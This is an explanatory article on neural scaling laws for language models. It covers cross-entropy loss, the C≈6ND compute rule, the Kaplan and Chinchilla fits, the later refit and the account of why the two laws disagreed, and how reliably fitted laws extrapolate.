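# Scaling laws and predictable large-scale behaviour in neural networks

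## The quantities involved: loss, size, data and compute

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a neural network's performance from the size of the network, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used to train it. The best-known laws concern language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. As these models get larger and train on more text, their average error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the curve is close to a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in resources cuts the error by about the same percentage. A reliable curve lets developers estimate a large model's performance from smaller, cheaper ones. This is useful because developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according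 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### Predicting the next token

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a long chain of simple arithmetic, in which layers of interconnected units multiply and add. The numbers they multiply by are adjustable and are called the network's parameters, or weights. The parameters start out random, and training changes them a little at a time so that the output improves.

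A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan's group used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. OLMo 2, a more recent open model, has 100,278, and each covers nearly five characters of ordinary web text on average. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the parameters so that the model would have given the token that did come next a somewhat higher probability. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token.

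Next-token prediction is older than large language models. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, point out that it is essentially the guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, played with human subjects to measure how predictable written English is.

To score a prediction, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared. A probability of 1 scores 0, a probability of one half scores 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred scores 4.61. Low scores are good, and confident mistakes are expensive. Suppose a model reads "The cat sat on the mat" and, starting from the first word, gives the five words that follow these (invented) probabilities:

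| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| sat | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| on | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| the | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| mat | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The average of the last column, 1.76, is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat per token. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is about 5.8 here. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among roughly six equally likely tokens. Some authors call the loss log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of the perplexity. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

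The logarithm also links prediction to compression. In information theory, a token of probability p needs a code of length −log p, so a model with lower loss could store the same text in less space. This is why Scheibner et al. call the same quantity a "code length".

### Size, data and compute

The usual laws use three quantities: the number of parameters, N; the number of tokens in the training run, D; and compute, C, which is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) the run takes.

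Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, out of the parameter count N because the trends came out cleaner without them. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) includes them. The choice hardly matters for large models, but embeddings can be a sizeable share of a small model's parameters. The number of tokens processed, D, equals the number of unique tokens only if the run goes through its data once. Hoffmann's group trained a model named Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, and even that run went through its small Wikipedia portion more than three times.

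Compute follows from the other two, approximately:

C ≈ 6ND

The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The forward pass, which processes the token, uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as many, or 4. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. This rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as part of the work of relating each token to the earlier ones. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with an itemised count for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the itemised count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the rule's estimate.

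Applied to some large models of 2020 to 2022, with sizes and token counts as Hoffmann's group lists them, the rule gives:

| Model | N | D | 6ND, in FLOP | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 20 |

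Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same amount of training compute, but Chinchilla was a quarter of the size, trained on much more data, and did better on a large range of tests. The loss at a given compute C therefore depends on how the compute is split between parameters and data. Reports usually assume the compute-optimal split, which makes the loss as low as the budget allows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter as the rule of thumb, but adds that it is optimal only for lowering training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer expecting many users may prefer to train a smaller model for far longer, because it will be cheaper to run.

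### The shape of the law

With the split settled, the loss L depends on compute alone, and the standard form is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where E, A and α are constants that researchers fit to measured losses. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, introduced the names for the two parts. E is the irreducible loss, a floor that remains however large C becomes. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss, and only this part follows a power law.

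A floor on the loss makes sense because text is not fully predictable. After "The cat sat on the", a writer may put "mat" or "sofa", and a perfect model could do no better than give each its true probability. It would still have some loss at every uncertain word, and the average of this loss is the entropy of the text. A real model's additional loss measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones, and is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Henighan's group identified the fitted floor with the entropy and the reducible loss with the divergence.

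Moving E to the left and taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log A − α·log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Plot reducible loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, so that each step along an axis multiplies by ten, and a power law appears as a straight descending line. The total loss L, plotted the same way, bends and flattens as it nears E.

The reducible loss falls smoothly and predictably as compute grows, but slowly, at a rate set by the exponent α. If α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible loss requires increasing compute by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million.

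Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of about 0.050 for compute, but they fitted their curve without a floor, so the exponent describes total loss. Henighan and colleagues found floors for images and video. For language, they also fitted a curve without a floor, which gave an exponent of 0.048, and wrote that they could not yet get a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language. If there is a floor, a fit without one gives too low an exponent for the reducible loss, because the part of the loss that cannot shrink makes the total fall more slowly, in percentage terms, than the reducible part.

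Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a floor for language, using more than 400 models:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The second term is the penalty for a finite network, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. As compute grows and is split optimally between network size and data, the two penalties stay in fixed proportion, and both fall as C to the power −(0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about −0.15. At that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, and halving it takes roughly ninety times the compute. The difference between a factor of ninety and a factor of a million comes largely from whether the formula includes a floor, so an exponent means little unless the floor is reported with it.

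A small error in the estimated floor makes a large difference to the reducible loss. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is the floor and only 0.25 is reducible. If the true floor were 1.60, the reducible part would be more than a third larger. There is also some reason to think that text has no single floor. Scheibner and colleagues gave four models progressively longer stretches of web text and found that the loss per character kept falling up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, although poetry did seem to reach a plateau. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) builds the same dependence on context length into its theory.

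That paper assumes that uncertainty about the next token falls as a power of the amount of preceding text before settling at a limit. On either account, E depends on the kind of text, how much of it the model can see at once, and the vocabulary, since longer tokens are harder to guess. E is best treated as a constant fitted to one setup, and only loosely as a fact about English.

### Base models, later training and the calendar

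Everything so far concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a customer's complaint, it may write a reply or a second complaint. Developers then put the model through post-training, which includes training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training aims at useful behaviour, so the loss on ordinary text no longer measures success.

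The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements used to come largely from bigger models, more data and more compute in initial training, but since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. A scaling law fitted to the loss of base models does not cover these newer sources of progress.

The scaling formula relates loss to compute for one recipe, meaning one combination of architecture, data and training method. It does not include time, although recipes improve. Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, two years of better methods have the same effect as an eightfold increase in compute. Researchers account for such gains using effective compute, the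 amount an older recipe would have needed for the same result. A chart of model quality by release date therefore reflects both better methods and growing budgets, and its trend can change even if the law for each recipe does not.

According to a comment in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, running out of compute, or even of data, would not show a scaling law to be false. Only a change in how perplexity depends on compute would. A true law can still stop being useful if the next increase in scale is too expensive.

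### Totals and parts

It is odd that a formula with a handful of constants can give the average error of a large model, which has hundreds of billions of parameters that nobody set by hand. Gas pressure is a familiar case of the same kind in physics. A litre of air holds more than 10²² colliding molecules, too many for anyone to follow, but its pressure P obeys the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which needs only the volume V, the amount of gas n, the temperature T and a constant R. Halving the volume at a fixed temperature doubles the pressure, whatever any particular molecule is doing. Pressure is the combined effect of an enormous number of impacts, so the individual irregularities average out.

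The pressure of a gas is a macroscopic quantity because it aggregates over many molecules, while a list of the molecules' positions and speeds is a microscopic description. A neural network's loss is also macroscopic, since it averages over many predictions. The field of mechanistic interpretability produces microscopic descriptions of networks by working out what individual neurons or groups of connections do.

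Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) use the gas comparison in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They write that a theory tracking individual parameters in practical systems "seems all but hopeless", and that the quantities that follow laws most closely are typically aggregates. They also warn that most aggregates follow no simple, general law, and so may not be predictable.

The comparison with a gas is loose in two ways. Physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, but no theory yet predicts the exponents of scaling laws in advance across realistic networks and data. In that respect, scaling laws are more like Boyle's law in Boyle's own day, an unexplained pattern in measurements. Researchers can also read every parameter of a network exactly at every moment of training, which they can't do with the molecules of a gas, but the interactions are too complex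 for them to untangle.

*Effective Frontiers* (2026) expresses the reducible loss as the average remaining error across many separate patterns in the data. Two models could therefore have the same loss but different strengths, with one better at French and the other at computer code.

Three questions remain, and they are easy to confuse. Do the regularities hold, and if so, over what range of sizes and budgets, and for which kinds of network? If they hold, what can we forecast from them, given that people care about what a model can do and hardly at all about its loss in nats per token? And if the total is predictable, how much can anyone learn, or need to learn, from the parts?

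## How the power laws were found and how one is fitted

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of examples it was trained on. Researchers were extrapolating such curves long before large language models existed. In *Learning Curves: Asymptotic Values and Rate of Convergence* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories worked on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Training a classifier on a large database took a lot of computation, so they wanted to predict how well each one would perform if trained on the whole database, without fully training the poor ones. Such a prediction requires the error at which the curve levels off (E in the scaling formula) and the rate at which it gets there (α).

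Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested whether the curves have the same shape across very different tasks. The group, at the Chinese company Baidu, took leading network designs for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. It cut each training set into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, and for every subset searched for the network size with the lowest error on held-out examples. The whole project used about 50 years of processor time. On every task, error fell as a power of the amount of data:

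| Task | Measure of error | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | Cross-entropy loss | 0.066 |
| Predicting characters | Cross-entropy loss | 0.094 |
| Translation, German to English | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 |
| Speech recognition | Share of characters wrong | 0.299 |
| Image classification | Top guess wrong | 0.309 |
| Image classification | Right answer not in top five guesses | 0.488 |

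With an exponent of 0.066, doubling the training text cut the loss on words by about 4.5%. Doubling the number of images cut wrong top guesses by 19%. Theory at the time mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, steeper than any in the table, and nobody could explain the gap.

Better network designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. For word prediction, Hestness and colleagues compared two quite different kinds of network and found almost the same exponent for both. Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates, lowered the loss for character prediction by about 5% but barely changed the slope.

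The power law held only in the middle of the curve of error against data size. With fewer than about 25 images in each of 1,000 categories, the image networks did no better than guessing. The group expected error to reach a floor with enough data, although none of its realistic tasks reached one. The error of a fixed-size network did level off once the network had more data than it could use. For translation, the curves for networks of fixed size had exponents of 0.30 or 0.36 and a constant term, while the curve through the best network at each data size had an exponent of 0.128 and no constant. The exponent can therefore differ greatly depending on whether the researcher holds network size fixed.

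Hestness's group varied the amount of data and adjusted the network size to match. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, treated error as a function of both data and network size, as the later laws for language models do.

### Three exponents for language models

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, concentrated on language and on the transformer, the network design that most large language models use. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out embeddings, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. To isolate the effect of one resource, they made sure that the others were not holding the model back:

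| Limiting resource | How they measured it | Exponent | Doubling it multiplies the loss by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Many sizes, each trained almost until it stopped improving | 0.076 | 0.95 |
| Data | One large model, trained on subsets of the text until its test loss stopped falling | 0.095 | 0.94 |
| Compute | The best model size for each budget | 0.050 | 0.97 |

The trends held as parameters varied by a factor of about a million, data by more than a hundred, and compute by a hundred million. Kaplan's group saw no sign of the curves bending at the upper end, but noted they must flatten eventually.

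The compute exponent includes a correction for batch size. Training programs process text in batches and update the parameters once per batch. Most of the runs used batches of about half a million tokens, which wastes compute when a model is small or early in training. The group estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a much smaller batch and fitted its law to those estimates.

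The group could measure size by parameter count alone because the network's shape made little difference. With the parameter count fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. A network of 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of one with 48 narrower layers. The law also applied to other text. Models trained on the Reddit-linked pages had a somewhat higher loss on books and Wikipedia, but it fell in parallel with the loss on the Reddit-linked pages as the models grew.

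For a developer with a fixed compute budget, the most consequential result was how to divide it between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the number of tokens as C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text. GPT-3 and several later models followed this advice.

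Henighan and colleagues then applied the approach to images, video, pairs of images and captions, and mathematical problems, and found that the loss followed a power law plus a constant in each. The constant is the floor that the loss approaches, but a model close to it can still be improving at something useful. When they trained image-generating models further to classify images, classification error kept falling smoothly with model size even as the loss on generating images levelled off.

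### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind re-examined how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. They analysed their training runs in three ways.

The simplest way to find the best model size for a given amount of compute is to fix a set of model sizes and vary the length of training. The group took sizes from 70 million to more than 10 billion parameters and trained each for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. Each run gives a curve of loss against compute. Small models have the lower loss at low compute because they can train on more text with the same compute, but larger models do better as compute increases. At 1,500 levels of compute, the group noted which model had the lowest loss and how many tokens it had been trained on. They plotted the parameters and tokens of these models against compute on logarithmic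 axes, and the straight lines they fitted gave an exponent of 0.50 for both.

Another way is to fix the compute. The group chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each one, giving the larger models fewer tokens so that every run within a budget used the same compute. For each budget, the final loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models can't make full use of their text and the largest get too little of it. The group fitted a parabola to each curve to find its lowest point, then fitted a line through the nine lowest points. The exponents were 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.

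The remaining way is to fit one formula to all the final losses at once:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The three terms are the floor, the penalty for a finite network and the penalty for finite text. A fitting program searches for the five constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. Hoffmann's group compared the logarithms of the losses and measured the mismatch with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs don't dominate the fit. Because this kind of search can settle on a poor answer near its starting point, the group repeated it from a grid of 4,500 starting points. The resulting exponents were 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

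All three analyses implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, and that DeepMind's own Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was far too large for its compute budget. The best size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The group trained Chinchilla at the top of that range. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% and did worse in only four subjects.

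This was strong evidence that Gopher was too big, but it could not show that 70 billion parameters was the best size, since the group had only these two comparable runs at that scale. Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer, which lowered the loss in the group's own tests and may explain part of the difference. A smaller experiment tested the two scaling laws more directly. At 10²¹ FLOP, the best size was about 4.7 billion parameters under Kaplan's law and about 2.9 billion under the new one. The group trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

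### From the formula to the split

For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the published formula's loss of 1.94 breaks down as follows:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28

≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The limited amount of text adds about twice as much to the loss as the limited size of the network. For Gopher, the same calculation gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99. Gopher's extra parameters lower the loss by 0.031 nats per token, but its shorter training raises it by 0.088.

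To find the best split for a budget C, use the rule C ≈ 6ND to replace D with C/(6N). The part of the loss that depends on the split is then a function of N alone:

A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

At the bottom of the valley the slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to N, setting the result to zero and multiplying through by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The condition has a simple meaning. With compute fixed, a network that is 1% larger must train on about 1% fewer tokens. This cuts the size penalty by α percent and raises the data penalty by β percent. As long as the saving is greater than the cost, the network should grow, and the best split is where they are equal. Solving for N and D gives

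N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The exponents for how the best parameter and token counts grow with compute therefore depend only on α and β. If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute. If β is smaller than α, the data penalty shrinks more slowly, so tokens have to grow faster than parameters.

For Chinchilla, the two sides of the condition are 0.34 × 0.083 ≈ 0.028 and 0.28 × 0.163 ≈ 0.046. The first is smaller, so by the published formula even Chinchilla was too large. The formula puts the optimum for its budget at about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, but the predicted loss there is only 0.007 nats lower. Kaplan's group estimated that changing only a network's random starting values shifts the loss by about 0.02. Because the loss changes so little near the optimum, small errors in an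 experiment or a fit can greatly change the estimate of where the optimum is.

### Errors in the published formula

The 32 billion figure should have looked suspicious, because the other two analyses put the optimum for this budget close to Chinchilla's real size. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the fit at the research group Epoch AI. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered them from a chart in the paper. The position of each dot gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They set aside five runs with extremely little text for their size and fitted the formula to the other 240:

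L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Part of the difference arises because the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. D is so large that this small change increases the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The more serious fault was that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best constants. Hoffmann's group had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that the program met its stopping rule too early. One of the group's lead authors confirmed this.

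The same fault made the reported uncertainty far too small. The group had estimated it by refitting the formula to random samples of the runs, but each search stopped near where it started, so every sample gave almost the same answer. The paper reported that the exponent for parameters lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own interval was roughly fifty times wider.

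Applying each set of constants to Chinchilla's budget shows how much depends on them:

| Constants | Floor | Size term | Data term | Chinchilla's predicted loss | Best split for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 32 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens |
| Before rounding | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 | 41 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens |
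| Refitted | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 73 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |

The refit hardly changes the predicted loss, but it divides that loss differently. The floor is higher, the two penalties are nearly equal, and only 0.16 of Chinchilla's loss is reducible, compared with 0.25 under the printed constants. The best split is close to 20 tokens per parameter, almost exactly the ratio Hoffmann's group used for Chinchilla. The correction therefore removed the only disagreement among the analyses, which strengthened the main conclusion.

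The individual constants remain uncertain. The refitted B of 2,085 has a standard error of 1,293, and including the five discarded runs raises the estimate to 12,530. The exponent for splitting compute between parameters and tokens stays at 0.51 either way, but a small uncertainty in it leads to a wider range of predictions as the fit is extrapolated to more compute. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

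### Why the two laws disagreed

The difference between exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 is too large to come from rounding. If compute grows a thousandfold, the model should be about 155 times larger with an exponent of 0.73 and about 32 times larger with 0.50.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan's group because of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from near zero during a short warm-up, then lower it gradually, and the final lowering improves the loss. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every run, designed for about 130 billion tokens. After 10 billion tokens, the learning rate had barely begun to fall, so the loss measured at that point was higher than it would have been with a schedule designed for a run of that length.

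The explanation was plausible, but Hoffmann's group had not tested whether it changed the exponent. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, did. They trained 16 sizes of model, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. They began by imitating the original set-up and then corrected it one step at a time, estimating the exponent for parameters after each change:

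| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the original | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Output layer included in size and compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning rate lowered to suit each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate, with batch size and optimizer settings tuned for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's group had corrected that figure for batch size. Before the correction, they had found 0.88. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they combined well-tuned batch sizes with the original counting and warm-up.

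The largest change came from counting the output layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out missed about 10% of the compute in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest, and this raises the exponent. Suppose the best model becomes 100 times larger when compute grows 10,000-fold, an exponent of 0.5. If the count misses nine-tenths of the smaller model's parameters, and so nine-tenths of its compute, the model appears to grow 1,000-fold while compute appears to grow 100,000-fold, giving an apparent exponent of 0.6.

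The warm-up distorted the small models in a different way. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the smallest ones should have trained in total, so they needed extra tokens to get past it. Because this raised the best number of tokens at small budgets, that number seemed to grow slowly with compute, and the best model size seemed to grow fast. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the warm-up's length in tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

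The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann's group had blamed, moved the exponent by only about 0.03. The final set-up never lowers the learning rate and still gives an exponent close to 0.5. Lowering the rate improves the loss, and by more in larger runs, but it has little effect on where the optimum lies.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached the main cause almost entirely on paper. If a network keeps its proportions as it grows, its embeddings grow with its width, while the rest grows with roughly the cube of the width. From Chinchilla's family of models they estimated that

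total parameters ≈ N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

where N here leaves out the embeddings. At 10 million parameters, the embeddings double the total. At a billion they add about 5%, and at Chinchilla's size well under 1%. Pearce and Song put this relation into Chinchilla's loss formula and simulated 20 models over the range of sizes that Kaplan's group had used. The exponent for parameters came out between 0.74 and 0.78, although the formula they started from gives about 0.5. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

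Pearce and Song argue that if the parameter count leaves out embeddings, the relation between compute and the best model size curves instead of following a power law, so a straight line fitted to the small-scale part has a misleading slope. Their analysis also explains most of the difference in how fast loss falls with compute. Fitting a formula without a floor to the simulated small models gave an exponent of about 0.07, close to the 0.057 that Kaplan's group found before its batch correction. The underlying formula, which has a floor, gives 0.16 to 0.18. Pearce and Song therefore recommend counting every parameter and always fitting a floor.

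The two investigations used different methods and agree that counting was the largest cause. Only Porian and colleagues identified the warm-up problem. Their experiments were much smaller than Hoffmann's, but this matters less because all the faults they found arise in small experiments. In a large model, the output layer is a tiny share of the total, a fixed warm-up takes up little of the training, and the loss is less sensitive to tuning.

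The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still attributes the original error to extrapolating from the early part of training runs. Hoffmann's group suspected something similar, but in the 2024 experiments that explanation accounted for only a small part of the gap.

### Fitting a law in 2026

A careful fit now takes little compute compared with the runs it informs. For one of their constant-learning-rate fits, Porian and colleagues used 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP on training runs, less than a three-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, and about as much again on the search for good settings. From these runs they predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's budget to within 15% of the size DeepMind chose. They also trained one model with more compute than any in the fit, and its loss was on the predicted curve.

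Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed published scaling laws in *(Mis)Fitting* and found disagreement on questions as basic as the best ratio of tokens to parameters. They point out that the equation, the training set-up and the fitting method can each change the result. The data may matter too. Hoffmann's group found an exponent of 0.50 on one collection of web pages and 0.53 on computer code. The Chinese company DeepSeek found 0.58 on OpenWebText2 and attributed the higher figure to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got only 0.52 on the same collection, and suspect that DeepSeek's runs were large enough to repeat some of the data.

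*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, an August 2026 post based on experience of training models, objects that people now treat scaling laws as "obvious and almost trivial". Much of the difficulty is in tuning. Hestness and colleagues were already using the straight line to check their settings in 2017. When their larger language models drifted above it, they adjusted the batch size and learning rate, which closed much of the gap. Porian and colleagues found that a power law with a floor extrapolated well for their tuned models and badly for the others.

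This makes the evidence for the laws slightly circular, since researchers who expect a straight line will keep tuning until they get one. But a point that reaches the line after better tuning is still a real measurement of the loss a network of that size can achieve. Because of the circularity, a fitted law describes only models whose settings suit their size. A developer who copies a small model's settings into a much larger one may miss the predicted loss even if the law is correct.

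## How far a fitted law can be extrapolated

### The GPT-4 predictions

A fair test of an extrapolated scaling law is a prediction recorded before the large run ends. The clearest public example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Repeating a run of GPT-4's size with different settings was too expensive, so OpenAI had to use small models to judge whether its methods would work at full scale.

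OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from a series of small models trained with the same methods, none using more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured their losses on internal company code kept out of the training set and fitted a power law with a floor to the results. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without looking at any partial results, and GPT-4's final loss fell on the predicted curve.

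The company also tried to predict an ability. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems in the language Python, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. For the smaller models, OpenAI found that

−(average of log pass rate) ≈ a·C^(−k)

where a and k are positive constants. As compute C grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, which corresponds to a pass rate of 100%. These smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company sorted the problems into six groups by how hard the smaller models found them, and recorded its predictions before training finished. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

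OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because very low pass rates are hard to estimate on a logarithmic scale. If a model fails 100 attempts in a row, its true pass rate might be one in 200 or one in a million, and the negative logarithms of those rates are 5.3 and 13.8. But forecasts would be most useful for the problems that small models almost never solve. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, the larger of its earlier models had done worse than the smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

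Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's test of predicting GPT-4's loss from smaller models. The company didn't publish the model size, training compute or dataset, and its charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. It described the loss prediction as highly accurate but gave no figure for the error. This is also a single success, and companies have less reason to publish predictions that fail. Still, predicting a loss across four orders of magnitude in compute is much stronger evidence that a law can be extrapolated than fitting a curve closely to finished runs.

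Developers still work this way. Microsoft AI's June report (2026) on its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 describes the pretraining as a simple scaling approach built on repeated, experimentally tested improvements to architecture and data. According to *MAI-Thinking-1*, a summary of that report, the team judged changes to its training data with a "scaling ladder", a series of increasingly large models that it used to predict performance at the final size.

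### What makes a fit fragile

Few teams can afford many large runs, and a fit to only a few points can mislead. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) charts the loss of one company's models on held-out mathematics problems at four levels of compute. It measures loss in bits per byte of text instead of per token, so that models with different vocabularies can be compared.

| Training compute, FLOP | Loss, bits per byte | Improvement on the row above |
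|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.890 | |
| 10²² | 0.770 | 0.120 |
| 10²³ | 0.647 | 0.123 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.587 | 0.060 |

Magic fitted its curve to all four of its runs, so the curve did not predict any of them. A straight line through only the first three runs on logarithmic axes gives about 0.55 at 10²⁴ FLOP, where the measured value was 0.587. The line reaches 0.587 with less than half that compute. Adding a floor would not have helped, because a power law above a floor must improve by less with each tenfold increase in compute, and here the second improvement was slightly bigger than the first. The small final improvement could be due to noise, imperfect settings or a real bend in the curve, and four points are too few to tell which.

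Even when a law is fitted to more runs, a small error in the exponent matters more the further the law is extrapolated. If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the predicted reducible loss is off by about 2% after one tenfold increase in compute, 10% after four and 20% after eight.

An error in the floor is harder to notice, because the exponent can adjust to hide it. Take an invented case in which the true law is

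L = 1.80 + 0.60·(C/10¹⁹)^(−0.18)

and a researcher has three perfectly measured runs, at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, but believes that the floor is 1.70. Subtracting 1.70 from each loss and fitting a straight line to the logarithms gives an exponent of 0.143 instead of 0.18.

| Compute, FLOP | True loss | Loss from the mistaken fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.400 | 2.397 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.196 | 2.201 |
| 10²¹ | 2.062 | 2.060 |
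| 10²³ | 1.914 | 1.886 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.850 | 1.796 |

Over the three runs, the mistaken fit is off by at most 0.005 nats, about a quarter of the difference that Kaplan's group expected from random starting values alone, so the researcher could not detect the mistake from the data. At 10²⁵ FLOP, its prediction is 0.054 nats too low. This is below the true floor, so no amount of compute would reach it.

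Leaving the floor out altogether is worse. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the losses of six models from Pythia, an open family trained on 300 billion tokens. Fitting without a floor gave an exponent for parameters little more than half as large as fitting with one, and a mean squared error almost ten times higher.

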